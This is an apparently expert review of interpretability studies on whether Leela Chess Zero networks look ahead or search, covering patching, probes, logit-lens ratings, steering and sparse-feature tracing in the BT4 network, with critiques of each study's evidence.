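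A cleaner test would use pairs of positions with the same first move and the same available squares but different follow-ups. For instance, Ng6+ might work in one position because it allows a rook mate on h4, and in the other because it allows a queen mate on h3, with the rook still able to reach h4. If h4 matters only because it is a busy square, it should matter about equally in both positions. If the network uses the future move, the largest effect should shift from h4 in the first position to h3 in the second.

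Even that wouldn't rule out a learned pattern that spans several moves, as a commenter on Jenner's post argued using the same puzzle. On this view, Leela has learned that Ng6 tends to work when the king is on h8, g8 is covered and a rook can reach the h-file, along with exceptions, such as when a black bishop can drop back to h6. Such a pattern also depends on whether h4 is available, so ablating that square would give the same result either way. Jenner replied that memorised patterns and general algorithms lie on a continuous spectrum, and placed Leela somewhere in the middle, mainly because the same attention heads are involved in a broad range of positions.

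The ablations support this reply to some extent. If the network only stored separate patterns, there would be no obvious reason for so much information to pass through one weight in L12H12's attention grid, at a position that depends on where the two moves land. It is harder to say how general the mechanism is, or whether it amounts to search.

### Chosen positions and solved puzzles

Jenner and colleagues chose positions where look-ahead was likely. Jenner writes in the post that, anecdotally, the mechanisms are much less prevalent in random positions. The study doesn't cover ordinary positions, where good decisions account for much of Leela's strength. Jenner guessed in the interview that some look-ahead always happens but has little influence when simpler heuristics are enough to choose a move. The study's error bars don't measure how well the results hold in other positions, since they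 reflect only the limited number of puzzles and, for the probes, differences between training runs.

The researchers used only puzzles that Leela solved because, when Leela plays a wrong move, it may be considering any of many wrong lines, and they wouldn't know which follow-up to look for. The 92% accuracy therefore applies only to positions where Leela has found the solution, and the original study doesn't show what happens to the follow-up when Leela plays something else.

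Sandmann and colleagues later relaxed this restriction. They applied the same filters to the "forgotten" puzzles, where the correct move ranks first in some intermediate layer but Leela finally chooses another. To ensure that Leela could find the rest of the line, they required it to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the correct first move had been played. This left 8,648 puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones selected by the original criteria.

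All three kinds of evidence reappeared in the forgotten puzzles. The follow-up square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. Removing the single weight in L12H12 lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of these puzzles, and in 61.6% of them it had a larger effect than removing the other 4,095 weights together. Probes identified the follow-up with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

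In one forgotten puzzle, the correct move is a queen sacrifice that leads to mate on the next turn. Its probability reaches 88% in an intermediate layer but ends at 5.8%, and removing the one weight in L12H12 lowers that to 1.0%. Leela therefore uses information about the follow-up even when it doesn't play the move that allows it. This extends the original finding to some of Leela's mistakes, but not to puzzles in which the correct move doesn't rank first at any layer.

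## Leela Chess Zero: how far it looks ahead and whether this is search

Jenner and colleagues found that when Leela chooses a sacrifice, it uses information about the follow-up move that makes the sacrifice work. They examined one line of play per puzzle and didn't test whether Leela compares that line with others, as a search would. Later studies examined longer lines and pairs of competing lines, and recorded which move ranked highest after each layer. One critic argues that all of this evidence can be explained without search, or even calculation.

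### Three claims

People who disagree about whether Leela "searches" are often defending different claims:

| Claim | What the network does | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead along one line | Uses a later move of its own to choose the next one | Disturbing information about the later move lowers the score of the next one |
| Comparison of lines | Follows two or more candidate moves to their consequences and picks the better one | Disturbing the later part of one line shifts the choice to the other |
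| General search | Generates moves and replies, evaluates the resulting positions and passes the results back, whatever the position | The same components do this in many kinds of position, including unfamiliar ones, and the opponent's replies affect the choice |

The opponent's replies matter for the last claim because a line is only as good as the best answer to it.

A single pass also limits how much the network can search. A search program like AlphaZero's runs many simulations per move, each building on the earlier ones. Leela's network goes through its 15 layers once, so a head in layer 12 can't work on its own output, and repeating a step takes another copy of it in a later layer. Any search within the pass must therefore be short, and trouble with long lines is not evidence against a short search.

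### Lines of up to seven moves

Cruz counts each player's turn as a move, starting with the one Leela is about to play, so the seventh move is Leela's fourth. Cruz labels each puzzle by the squares where its moves land. The first destination is 1, and each new square gets the next number. The knight sacrifice Ng6+ hxg6, Rh4 is a 112 puzzle because the knight and the pawn both land on g6. The royal fork Nc7+ Ke7, Nxa8 is a 123 puzzle.

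Cruz patched the destination squares in the original set of about 22,000 puzzles for lines of three and five moves, and in 2,200 new puzzles for lines of seven. Groups with fewer than 50 puzzles were left out. For the fifth move, the effect depends on how the last three moves relate to each other:

| Last three destinations | Example | Effect of patching the fifth move's square |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, C: the opponent captures on A, and the player then moves elsewhere | 11223 | Strong |
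| A, B, C: all different | 11234 | Moderate |
| A, C, C: the player captures on the square the opponent just moved to | 11233 | Barely visible |

The effects for the third move follow the same order, largest in group 112 and smallest in group 122. For the seventh move, the effect is small in every group, and the AAC and ABC patterns are about equal. In group 1123456, a probe for the seventh destination does only slightly better than the same probe on a network with random weights.

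Cruz writes in the abstract that Leela can process information up to seven moves ahead. The fifth move clearly matters in some groups of puzzles, but there is little evidence that the seventh does. The seven-move puzzles also passed looser filters. The weak network could give the first move a probability of up to 20%, so some of these puzzles may be solvable by simple heuristics. Leela only had to give a probability of at least 50% to the first three moves of each line, so in some puzzles it might not find the seventh move even from the position just before it.

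The attention head L12H12 offers better evidence of a general mechanism. In puzzles of the 11223 type, it carries information from the fifth move's square to the squares of the first and third moves. Cruz concludes that the head responds to the pattern AAC wherever it occurs in the line, rather than to a particular move number. One would expect a procedure to reuse a component in this way.

The rule has exceptions. In 12334 puzzles, it predicts that L12H12 will mainly carry information from the fifth move, but the head carries it from the third. In 12344 puzzles, the head seems to do something else. These failures deserve some weight because Cruz derived the rule from the same puzzles. Other heads matter more in some positions, such as L12H17 in longer lines that don't end in checkmate. In 12233 and 12234 puzzles, no single head has a strong effect.

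The evidence that Leela uses the opponent's moves in choosing its own is weaker. Probes predict the squares of the second and fourth moves with high accuracy, but patching those squares has no significant direct effect in any group where they differ from the player's own destination squares. This weakens the claim that Leela does general search, which would choose between lines based on the opponent's replies. But the replies may again have been too obvious to need much computation.

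### Two lines at once

To test whether Leela compares lines, Cruz selected puzzles in which it gives at least 30% probability to each of two first moves, and then at least 70% to one reply and one follow-up in each line. One line had to be the puzzle's solution, neither could end in checkmate, and the four squares of the two first moves and two follow-ups had to be different. Of the 4,062,423 puzzles in the Lichess database, 609 qualified.

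Patching the square of the first move in one line (B) consistently raised the odds of the first move in the other (A), and vice versa. Patching the square of B's follow-up often raised the odds of A's first move too. The effects were smaller than with a single line, and the four groups that Cruz plots contain only 36 to 111 puzzles each.

So Leela seems to use the later part of both lines. It is less clear whether it compares them, because probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering B's probability raises A's. Suppose Leela gives A 50%, B 45% and all other moves 5%, and patching B's follow-up lowers B's logit by 1 but leaves A's unchanged. A's probability still rises to 70%, an increase of 0.84 in its log odds. The network could be assessing each line separately, leaving the comparison to the final step that turns logits into probabilities.

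The ablations fit this simpler account. When both lines have the AAC pattern, L12H12 moves information from each follow-up to its own first move, and no significant information passes between the lines. Some did pass between them in a few positions that Cruz composed with two separate mates. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) is also about parallel pathways for candidate moves, in the newer Leela network BT4. Measuring logits instead of log odds would help to show whether the network compares the lines before the output. It would be doing so if patching B's follow-up changed the logit of A's first move.

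### The leading move after each layer

Sandmann and colleagues used the logit lens to see what Leela would play if it stopped early. Each layer of Leela computes

h′ = norm(αh + attention(h))

next h = norm(αh′ + MLP(h′)),

where norm rescales the vector and α is a constant of about 2.34. To read layer k, they set the attention and MLP outputs of all later layers to zero but keep the rescaling, so the vector reaches the policy head in roughly the form that the head expects.

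They then had the layers play each other. The table gives the resulting ratings and the leading move in one puzzle. The solution is the familiar knight sacrifice with the colours reversed. Black plays Ng3+, White's h-pawn captures the knight, and Rh6 is checkmate.

| After layer | Elo | Leading move | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 351 | Qf2, a queen move | 24% |
| 0 | 609 | Qxe5, a capture | 23% |
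| 5 | 993 | Rxe5, a capture | 24% |
| 6 | 997 | Ng3+ | 27% |
| 10 | 1082 | Qg1+, a check that loses the queen | 47% |
| 11 | 1117 | Ng3+ | 39% |
| 12 | 1356 | Rh6 | 52% |
| 13 | 1670 | Ng3+ | 49% |
| 14 (full network) | 2268 | Ng3+ | 88% |

Leela's final choice of move seems to emerge mostly in the late layers, rather than through steady refinement of the same answer. Playing strength rises with almost every layer, but the last three layers account for 1,151 of the 1,917 points gained since the input. Puzzle scores also climb fastest at the end, especially on hard puzzles. Each layer's ranking of the moves has almost no correlation with the final ranking until about layer 12. Some of this pattern could come from the limits of the lens.

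With a collection of heuristics, the leading move would change more often between layers, as heuristics that favor captures give way to ones that favor checks and then to subtler ones. Sandmann and colleagues describe the sequence in much this way. But a search would also drop a move once it found the refutation. Qg1+ loses its lead after layer 10, and the table doesn't show whether the network refuted it or other considerations outweighed it.

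Rh6 leads at layer 12, which is curious because it is the mating move played one turn too early. Sandmann and colleagues interpret it as an ordinary rook lift, but it could also be a side effect of look-ahead. The policy head uses the vector at h6 to score Rh6, so information there that a rook will be strong on h6 later might raise the move's score now. One puzzle isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but it would be easy to check how often the follow-up move leads too early.

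Discarded *correct* moves are more informative. A search that had found a forced mate would have no reason to give it up.

### Correct moves found and dropped

Leela does give up such moves. In 45.6% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, the solution ends in checkmate, and about half of these are mates in two. The correct moves are mostly checks and captures, and 87.3% of the lines involve a sacrifice. In 68.3% of cases, Leela plays a quiet move instead. The same search that produced Leela's training data puts 93.1% of its visits on the correct move in these puzzles, so the training goal doesn't favor the quiet move.

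Sandmann and colleagues conclude that look-ahead computes the solution and that a learned preference for safe play then overrides it. The look-ahead evidence from the previous section supports the first claim, but a move's lead at some intermediate layer is weak evidence that look-ahead found it. In one forgotten mate in two, the solution is a queen sacrifice that captures on b1. It already has 63% probability after layer 0, when almost any capture scores well, so heuristics may have favored it without any look-ahead. It ends at 36.0%, just behind a pawn move at 36.1%.

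Most forgotten solutions last longer than a brief bias toward captures would explain. In 63.4% of the puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the final layer's attention step, so only that layer's MLP could have displaced it.

To estimate how often look-ahead is necessary, the team took 2,068 forgotten puzzles where patching indicated look-ahead and the correct move led after layer 13. They removed the link from the follow-up square to the first move's square:

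| Attention weights removed | Correct move loses the lead |
|---|---|
| The link in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| All other weights in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| The links in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| The largest other weight in each of these heads | 7.5% |

Sandmann and colleagues call the figures for the links lower bounds because information about the follow-up can take other routes. Even so, without the two best-known links, the correct move still keeps its lead in more than half of the puzzles, and heuristics may be enough to find it in some of them.

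To counter the preference for safety, they calculated which direction in the activations makes Leela give more weight to reducing the opponent's threats, and shifted layer 13's activations the opposite way. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On the 10,000 puzzles that Ruoss and colleagues used, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, while shifts in random directions had much less effect.

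But the same shift solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, where there was no earlier solution to uncover. (This figure, the 519 puzzles gained and the 62.4% recovery rate for forgotten puzzles together imply about 450 forgotten puzzles and 690 that no layer solved.) The winning move in a puzzle is usually sharp, so a general push towards sharp moves will raise the score whether or not the network has looked ahead. Sandmann and colleagues tested part of this explanation by measuring how closely each concept tracks captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves. Steering works somewhat better with concepts that track them more closely, but steering with the opponent's threats works better than this relationship predicts. The evidence for a preference for safety is therefore fairly good. The evidence that Leela has fully solved these puzzles is weaker, since the median probability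 of the correct move after layer 13 is only 26%.

### The case for patterns

The commenter p.b., who argued that Leela may have learned patterns spanning several moves, developed the objection in *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). Patching and ablation can't rule out such patterns, because a pattern can also depend on the follow-up square.

Unfamiliar positions are a better test of whether the network searches. A search applies the same steps to any position, so it can find new combinations. A network that relies on stored patterns needs many examples of each pattern and its exceptions. Long combinations are almost always new, so such a network should have no way to verify them.

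To test this, p.b. collected 193,704 composed chess problems, which look unlike positions from games and have solutions designed to be hard to guess. p.b. then removed problems with unusual rules, faulty solutions or more than one winning move, which left 1,895, including 1,274 forced mates in fewer than ten moves. Leela's first choice was correct in slightly more than half.

Three results looked unlike calculation:

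- Leela solved longer mates *more* often than shorter ones.
- Its predicted chance of winning was about 40% for the mates it solved, whatever their length, and about 30% for those it missed. A player who had seen the mate would be nearly certain.
- When White was far behind in material, the predicted chance fell to about zero, even in problems that Leela solved.

Jenner replied that these problems are probably too hard for Leela, which often gets the first move right because that move looks natural. His team had discarded puzzles that a weak network could solve, so a correct answer was better evidence that Leela had found the tactic. The critic had considered such a filter but expected people to object that it selected problems that networks do badly on.

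The result for length is also weak evidence about short look-ahead. A mate in nine takes 17 turns, and Cruz's effects have nearly vanished by the seventh, the turn on which a mate in four ends. If Leela can look only a few turns ahead, it has to guess in both a mate in six and a mate in nine. The post also suggests that shorter problems may have more surprising first moves, because the composer has fewer later moves in which to put the surprise.

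Sandmann and colleagues have since reported that, in puzzles from real games, Leela's average predicted chance of winning is 63.0% when it solves the puzzle and 21.6% when it forgets the solution. This 41-point gap is much larger than the gap of about 10 points in the composed problems, and it fits Jenner's explanation. However, the solved and forgotten puzzles differ in other ways, and the comparison doesn't control for material, which mattered a lot in the composed problems.

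They also found that the predicted chance roughly matches Leela's own move probabilities:

chance of winning now ≈ Σ (probability of each move × chance of winning after it).

For forgotten puzzles, the left side averages 21.6% and the right side 23.0%. A prediction of 40% in a solved mate is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that Leela missed the mate. If Leela gave the winning move a probability of 45%, and predicted an 85% chance of winning after that move and 5% after any other, the weighted sum would be 41%. The prediction could be that low because Leela also gave probability to other moves, even if it had detected the mate.

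Jenner and the critic agree on more than the post's title suggests. Jenner finds it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and expects most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns. The critic accepts that the post's results are compatible with a mixture in which look-ahead occasionally helps, but rules out deliberate calculation as a substantial part of Leela's success. The experiment doesn't justify that conclusion, because it used composed problems, most of which may be too hard to solve in a single pass.

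The case against *general search* is stronger, and the forgotten puzzles add to it. Sandmann and colleagues ran the network on the position after Leela's chosen move and on the position after the correct move. In 97.0% of the puzzles, it rated the player's winning chances higher after the correct move. In those puzzles, looking one turn ahead with Leela's own evaluation would have been enough to choose correctly between the two moves. The network failed all of these puzzles, so they don't show how often it manages such a comparison elsewhere. When the search program examines just eight positions, Leela finds the correct move in 53.7% of the puzzles, and with 128 positions it does so in 92.0%.

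## Leela BT4: tracing one move through sparse features

Patching and ablation showed which squares matter when Leela looks ahead, but not what information those squares hold. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, published in April 2026, Lin, Jin and colleagues try to identify that information. They split both the attention and the MLPs of a Leela network into thousands of features, then followed the ones that affect a single move from the input to the policy head.

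The BT4 network has 191 million parameters and 15 layers, and it represents each square with 1,024 numbers. Without a search program, it solves 99.6% of Lichess puzzles with a mate in one, 97.0% of mates in two and 70.7% of mates in five. It also won all five games against one of the study's human annotators, a player rated above 2100.

### Replacing MLPs and attention

Maia-3's transcoder covered the MLPs of only two layers. Lin and colleagues trained a separate transcoder for each of BT4's 15 MLPs. From the MLP's input vector x at one square, it computes

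z = TopK(W_E x + b_E)

ŷ = W_D z + b_D,

where ŷ approximates the MLP's output. The vector z has 16,384 entries, one per feature. TopK keeps the 30 largest and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_D is the direction that one feature adds to the square's vector when it is active.

The MLPs may matter less than the attention layers. Lc0's developers found that larger MLPs barely improved their models, and they suspect that chess transformers don't rely much on MLPs. Tactics also require attention to combine information from different squares.

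Attention heads are hard to label because one head may have several unrelated functions, and several heads may share one function. Removing a whole head, such as L12H12, can therefore remove several functions at once. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this overlap attention superposition in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. About a quarter of the units they extracted from language models were spread over several heads.

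Their solution, low-rank sparse attention or "Lorsa", replaces a layer's heads with thousands of simpler ones. An ordinary BT4 head sends 32 numbers from one square to another, while a Lorsa feature sends only one:

v(j) = w · x(j)

z(i) = Σ α(i, j) v(j)

output at square i = z(i) u.

Here w and u are learned directions. The attention weights α(i, j) come from queries and keys as usual, plus Leela's position-dependent bias. Each of BT4's attention layers also has 16,384 features, and only the 30 strongest stay active at each square.

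Suppose a feature carries information about where White's bishops can go, and White has a bishop on d3. With invented numbers, let v be 4 at d3 and 0 everywhere else, and let h7 give d3 70% of its attention. The feature's activation at h7 is then 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, all of it from d3. Researchers can see where the feature is active and which squares contributed, but it is harder to see why h7 attends to d3, because that depends on full query and key vectors, which Lorsa doesn't reduce to single numbers.

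BT4 thus gets 30 replacement modules with 491,520 features in total. In any position, 57,600 features are active, counting a feature once for each square where it is active.

The replacements are fairly rough. In every module, the average error is less than 30% of the average size of the output, and the explained variance is above 60%. Both figures can be true of the same module because explained variance measures only the part of the output that varies between positions, and the constant b_D reproduces the rest. Suppose the squared length of the output averages 100, of which 77 is constant and 23 varies. An error of length 3 has a squared length of 9, which is 9% of the total but 39% of the part that varies.

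The attention modules in the middle layers explain the least variance. This is unfortunate for studying look-ahead, since patching the follow-up square had its largest effect in the middle layers of the older T82 network.

### Ratings by players and checks by rule

Three chess players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, scored features from 1 to 5 without knowing each feature's type. For consistency, meaning how well a feature's activations fit together, transcoder features averaged 4.15, attention features 3.73 and individual MLP neurons 2.05. The attention average is probably too low because the players didn't see which squares those features drew information from.

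The low score for neurons contrasts with recent results on language models. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that a neuron's strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of a transcoder feature, though its weaker ones were less so. When they retrained the transcoder, only the features that closely matched a neuron reappeared reliably. BT4 has 1,536 neurons per layer, so most of its 16,384 transcoder features can't each match a different neuron. Training a second set of features would show how many of those in this study are stable.

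Chess also allows a stricter test than human ratings. Lin and colleagues wrote rules for 21 features and measured precision (how often the rule holds where the feature is active) and recall (how often the feature is active where the rule holds). A feature counted as active on a square if it exceeded 10% of its highest activation. These are some of the results, with layers counted from zero:

| Layer and type | Label | Precision | Recall |
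|---|---|---|---|
| 0, transcoder | Enemy knight | 100% | 100% |
| 0, transcoder | Own pawn | 100% | 100% |
| 5, attention | Squares that an own knight can reach | 100% | 61.3% |
| 6, transcoder | Enemy piece that an own pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| 8, attention | Enemy rook or queen threatens check on a semi-open file | 98.3% | 39.5% |
| 1, attention | Own queen can give check next to the enemy king | 83.5% | 33.1% |
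| 3, transcoder | A check forces the loss of an own rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| 1, transcoder | Enemy queen threatens checkmate | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| 13, transcoder | Own queen or rook can give checkmate here | 64.5% | 75.2% |

The piece detectors are essentially perfect, but they only restate the input. The precision of the six tactical features ranges from 64.5% to 98.3%, and some of these figures depend heavily on how the researchers wrote the rule. The rule for the 98.3% feature is generous and accepts any square where an enemy rook or queen could give check within two moves, with up to two pieces in the way. The checkmate feature in layer 13 scores 64.5%, but its rule tests only whether the queen or rook can give *check* there, so its precision for checkmate is at most 64.5%.

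The feature for losing a rook or queen to a check has the opposite problem, because its rule is narrower than its label. The label would cover the royal fork from the first section once the knight is on c7 and Black is to move, but the rule counts only skewers. If the feature were active on the forked queen, the test would count this as an error. None of the 21 labels mentions a fork or a pin.

Lin and colleagues plausibly attribute low recall to feature splitting, where several features divide up a concept that the rule treats as one. But low recall also makes it easy to label a feature too broadly. For example, one attention feature is active only on squares of the same colour as the player's own king, with 100% precision and 8.6% recall. Half the board satisfies that rule, so a feature active only on the king's own square would have about 3% recall, also with 100% precision.

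The 21 features are also a selection. In a master's thesis on a small Othello transformer, Zhang (2026) scored features more systematically by fitting a decision tree over board properties to each one. In the first layer's transcoder, 58.1% of features reached an F1 score above 0.99. Scoring all of BT4's features this way would show whether the 21 are typical.

### From features to a pathway

To trace a move, Lin and colleagues remove features from the original network one at a time. If feature f has activation a and output direction d, they change the residual stream from h to

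h + αad,

with α = −1, and let the rest of the network run. They build what they call a reasoning pathway in four steps:

1. Remove each active feature and record the change in the move's probability.
2. Keep the 200 features with the largest influence.
3. Remove each of these again, and record how much the activations of the later ones change.
4. Draw an arrow wherever the change exceeds 10% of the later feature's activation.

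They then group features with similar meanings by hand, so that a person can read the diagram.

The best-known method for language models, from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), replaces a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, holds its attention patterns fixed and calculates the direct effect of each feature on the next. BT4's pathways instead come from interventions in the real network, where attention can change. This makes the effects more trustworthy, but an arrow from one feature to another means only that removing the first changes the second by some route, possibly through unlabelled components.

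The researchers checked that a feature's effect is roughly proportional to α. For ten features drawn from the 100 most influential, the correlation between α and the effect averaged about 0.96. So removing half of a feature has about half the effect of removing all of it. The effects of removing different features don't necessarily add up, though. If two features carry the same information, removing both may have a large effect even if removing only one has very little.

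### A checkmate with 28.8% probability

The main case study is a position where White can give checkmate at once, but BT4 prefers another move. This simplified position contains the relevant pieces:

```
8  . . . . . . . k
7  . . . q . r n p
6  . . . . . P . .
5  . . . . . . . .
4  . . . . . . . .
3  . . . B . . . Q
2  . . . . . P P P
1  . . . . . R K .
   a b c d e f g h
```

Qxh7 is checkmate. The bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7, and the knight on g7 blocks Black's rook from capturing the queen. In the original position, BT4 gives Qxh7+ 28.8%, the pawn capture fxg7+ 35.8% and Qxd7 26.1%.

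The network first has to move information about the bishop from d3 to h7. Lin and colleagues found three attention features that do this, in layers 1, 7 and 8. When they blocked the link from d3 to h7 in all three, the probability of Qxh7+ fell from 28.8% to 23.4%. When they instead subtracted twice the features' output (α = −2), it fell to 0.7%.

The smaller effect is more reliable. Subtracting a feature twice removes it and then adds the same amount of its opposite. The researchers justify this as a way to counteract similar features in other layers, but they don't report subtracting other features at h7 twice as a control, so the fall to 0.7% could come partly from the size of the disturbance.

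The second experiment uses an attention feature in layer 0 that marks squares an enemy rook defends along its rank. The feature is active on g7, where Black's rook defends the knight, but not on h7. Copying its activation to h7 should make the later layers treat the pawn there as defended. This change reduced the probability of Qxh7+ to 9.3%.

Several later features at h7 changed too, and four of them, including one for queen targets in layer 8, dropped to zero. The layer 13 feature that the researchers label a checkmate target lost only 31.5% of its activation. If Black could recapture on h7, Qxh7+ would still be check but no longer mate, so a real checkmate feature should have switched off. The partial drop suggests the feature responds at least partly to checks, as its rule does.

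The rook feature's label is also uncertain. Its listed rule includes the enemy knight as well as the rook's rank, which may be a mistake or may mean that the feature responds to *knights* defended by a rook. If it does, copying it to h7 would also add false information about a knight. Moving Black's knight off g7, which lets the rook defend h7, would help calibrate the result, because the probability of Qxh7+ in that position would show how much of the real effect the copied feature reproduces.

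For the third experiment, Lin and colleagues did make such a comparison. They removed White's pawn from g2, and separately removed only the "own pawn" feature at g2 in layer 0. The table shows each move's logit, with its probability in brackets:

| Position | Qxh7+ | fxg7+ | Qxd7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.04 (28.8%) | 2.26 (35.8%) | 1.95 (26.1%) |
| Without the g2 pawn | 3.59 (91.7%) | −2.29 (0.3%) | −1.42 (0.6%) |
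| Without the pawn feature | 3.53 (90.6%) | −0.79 (1.2%) | −2.24 (0.3%) |

This is strong evidence that the feature is the network's main record of the pawn, much like the direction Karvonen used to delete pawns from Chess-GPT's board. Both edits make BT4 choose the mate. Most of the change is in the logits of the other moves. If the logits of the two rival moves had fallen and nothing else had changed, the probability of Qxh7+ would still have risen to about 70%.

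The researchers' explanation is that BT4 gives too much weight to defence. The pawn on g2 protects the white queen on h3 and makes the king look safe, which supposedly biases the network towards a conservative move. They call this "defensive fixation".

The intermediate steps support this only weakly. Removing the pawn feature reduced a later "queen exchange" feature at h3 by 37%, which the paper interprets as a sign that the queen now counts as unprotected. But directly suppressing the queen-exchange feature, even at α = −2, raised the probability of Qxh7+ by only 3.6 percentage points, compared with 62 for removing the pawn feature. Copying an enemy-rook-threat feature from g2 to g7 lowered the probability of fxg7+ from 35.8% to 32.6%. Most of the g2 pawn's effect must therefore come through other pathways.

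At least part of the result has a simpler explanation. In the diagram, fxg7+ also wins easily with the pawn on g2, because White comes out a piece ahead. Without that pawn, fxg7+ is a blunder because Black replies Rxg7+, giving check along the open g-file, and White loses the queen. If the same is true of the original position, BT4 is right to abandon fxg7+ when the pawn is removed.

BT4 might also recognize the mate better than its 28.8% suggests. AlphaZero-style training rewards winning but not winning quickly, so a network loses little by dividing its probability among several winning moves. This doesn't explain everything, since Qxd7 would still win a piece in the diagram without the pawn. Comparing BT4's estimated winning chances after each of the three moves would help show whether it undervalues the mate or rates the moves almost equally. fxg7+ is also hard to call conservative, because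 it captures a knight with check.

### The same bishop information, sent three times

The three bishop features in the case study add very similar directions to the residual stream. Their pairwise cosine similarities are 0.82, 0.84 and 0.97, where 1 means identical and random pairs average 0.17. The features in layers 7 and 8 are the closest pair. Lin and colleagues call this similarity across layers cross-layer superposition.

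The effect of removing one feature can greatly understate the importance of the information that feature carries. If layer 7 no longer sends information about the bishop's reach to h7, layer 8 still does. The same problem affects studies that remove one attention head at a time and any ranking of features by their individual effects.

It also complicates the argument that a network should compute things early so that later layers can reuse them. Layer 1 already sends the bishop's reach to h7, but layers 7 and 8 send it again. The later features may strengthen a signal that has weakened, or may carry slightly different information that happens to point in a similar direction. Blocking each layer's link separately, and then in pairs, would show how far one link can replace another.

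A cross-layer transcoder, like the one for Maia-3, can represent repeated outputs with a single feature, and He and colleagues suggest a similar extension for attention. This would make the diagrams shorter, but they might misrepresent the computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a toy model with a known mechanism, such transcoders can rewrite a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations. Separate features for each layer may be safer for studying look-ahead, where the order of the steps matters.

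### Two moves with mostly different features

The researchers also compared the pathways of BT4's two most probable moves over larger sets of positions. They took the 100 most influential features for each move and calculated

path overlap = features in both sets / features in either set.

An overlap of 7.05% means that about 13 of each move's 100 features also appear in the other set.

| Positions | Average overlap | Shared features out of 100 (approximate) |
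|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 |
| First choice leads by at least 80 points | 1.63% | 3 |
| First choice leads by at most 20 points | 8.39% | 15 |
| Both moves start on the same square | 13.7% | 24 |
| Randomly chosen features | 0.17% | Fewer than 1 |

Features also affect others in their own pathway much more than those in the rival pathway. When BT4 is confident, removing an earlier feature changes later features in its own pathway by 67.1% on average, and those in the rival pathway by 1.8%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network evaluates candidate moves in parallel. This fits the simpler account of Cruz's experiments with two lines, in which the network assesses each line separately and compares them in the final conversion to probabilities.

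The low overlap may be partly an artefact of ranking features by their effect on move probabilities. For example, if only two moves have any probability, 60% and 40%, removing a feature might change these to 55% and 45%. If the researchers rank features by the size of their effect in either direction, this feature is equally important to both moves. If they keep only features that support a move, it belongs to only one move's pathway. They don't say which method they used, but the first would probably produce far more overlap than 7%. Ranking features by their effect on each move's logit would avoid the problem.

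Some of the separation also follows from the policy head, which scores a move using only its start and destination squares. The last layers have to store information about different moves on different squares, so it makes sense that the overlap nearly doubles when two moves start on the same square. Across 1,000 random positions, the share of the total effect that comes from a move's own two squares rises with depth and approaches 100% in the final layer.

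The network could also use the same mechanisms for different moves despite low overlap. In the study's notation, a feature at h7 and the same feature at d7 are separate items. If the overlap counts them separately, two moves could use all the same features on different squares and have no overlap. A general search would probably produce this pattern, because it would apply the same steps to every candidate move. Counting each feature once, regardless of its square, would better test whether BT4 reuses its components.

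### The knight sacrifice again

Lin and colleagues also traced the mate in two that Jenner and colleagues used as their main example, Ng6+ hxg6, Rh4.

BT4's pathway for Ng6+ includes features on g6 showing that Black's h7 pawn defends the square. It also includes a group of rook-attack features that are active on h4, an empty square. Attention features in the last layer then carry information from h4 to g6, where the policy head can use it to score the knight move.

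The experiments on T82 had shown that information from h4 reaches g6 and affects the choice of Ng6+. The pathway suggests that this information is about a rook attacking from h4. It also connects the tactical features to look-ahead in a single diagram. Because the pathway comes from a different Leela network, the basic pattern doesn't seem to be specific to T82.

But the "busy square" objection applies here too, because a rook-attack feature at h4 could describe the current board. Removing the knight would be one test. Without Ng6+, Black's pawn stays on h7 and there is no mate on h4. If the features at h4 represent the mate that follows the sacrifice, they should become much weaker. If they stay the same, they represent something about the rook and the h-file that the network uses to evaluate Ng6+, which is closer to a pattern than to a foreseen move.

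The researchers report no targeted interventions for this pathway like those in the first case study. The nodes and arrows have some causal support because they come from removing features, but the people who interpreted the diagram already knew the solution.

Two of the three remaining pathways combine attack or defence with a threat by the opponent:

- The opponent's queen and rook threaten mate on h7, and BT4 moves a knight to defend the square. An attention feature in layer 13 marks h7 as a square the knight can defend, and another in layer 14 sends this information back to the knight's destination.
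- BT4 chooses Qc4+, which attacks the king and also stops a mate by the opponent's queen. The pathway contains features for both.

The first of these also looks like look-ahead, because the knight defends h7 only after it has moved. It has been tested on only one position, but if the result held on others, it would be good evidence that the mechanism isn't limited to sacrifices.

The last example is a knight sacrifice on e5, to which BT4 gives 42.7%. The researchers say that even a strong human might miss it. In the move's pathway, they find features for opening the d-file, for a later queen check on f7 and for Black's reply Qe7. A feature for the reply would be interesting because studies of T82 found little sign that it uses the opponent's moves. But a strong player who looks through up to 200 features can probably find a sensible reason for almost any good move. Removing only the Qe7 feature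 and reporting how the logit of Ne5 changes would be more convincing than the diagram.

### The unlabelled remainder

All of these pathways leave out whatever the features fail to reproduce. Ameisen and colleagues' method represents the missing part as "error nodes" in its diagrams, so readers can see how much of an effect passes through unexplained parts. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares transcoders by their replacement score, the fraction of influence from input to output that avoids error nodes. BT4's pathways have neither error nodes nor a replacement score. Because the features can miss up to 40% of a module's variance, a pathway could omit an important step without showing that anything is missing.

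Lin and colleagues also don't report how well BT4 plays with all 30 modules replaced. Small errors can build up over many layers. Ameisen and colleagues replaced only the MLPs in their 18-layer language model, and even with their largest cross-layer transcoder, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original on only about half of a set of test prompts. BT4's replacement would have to approximate both the attention and the MLP in every layer.

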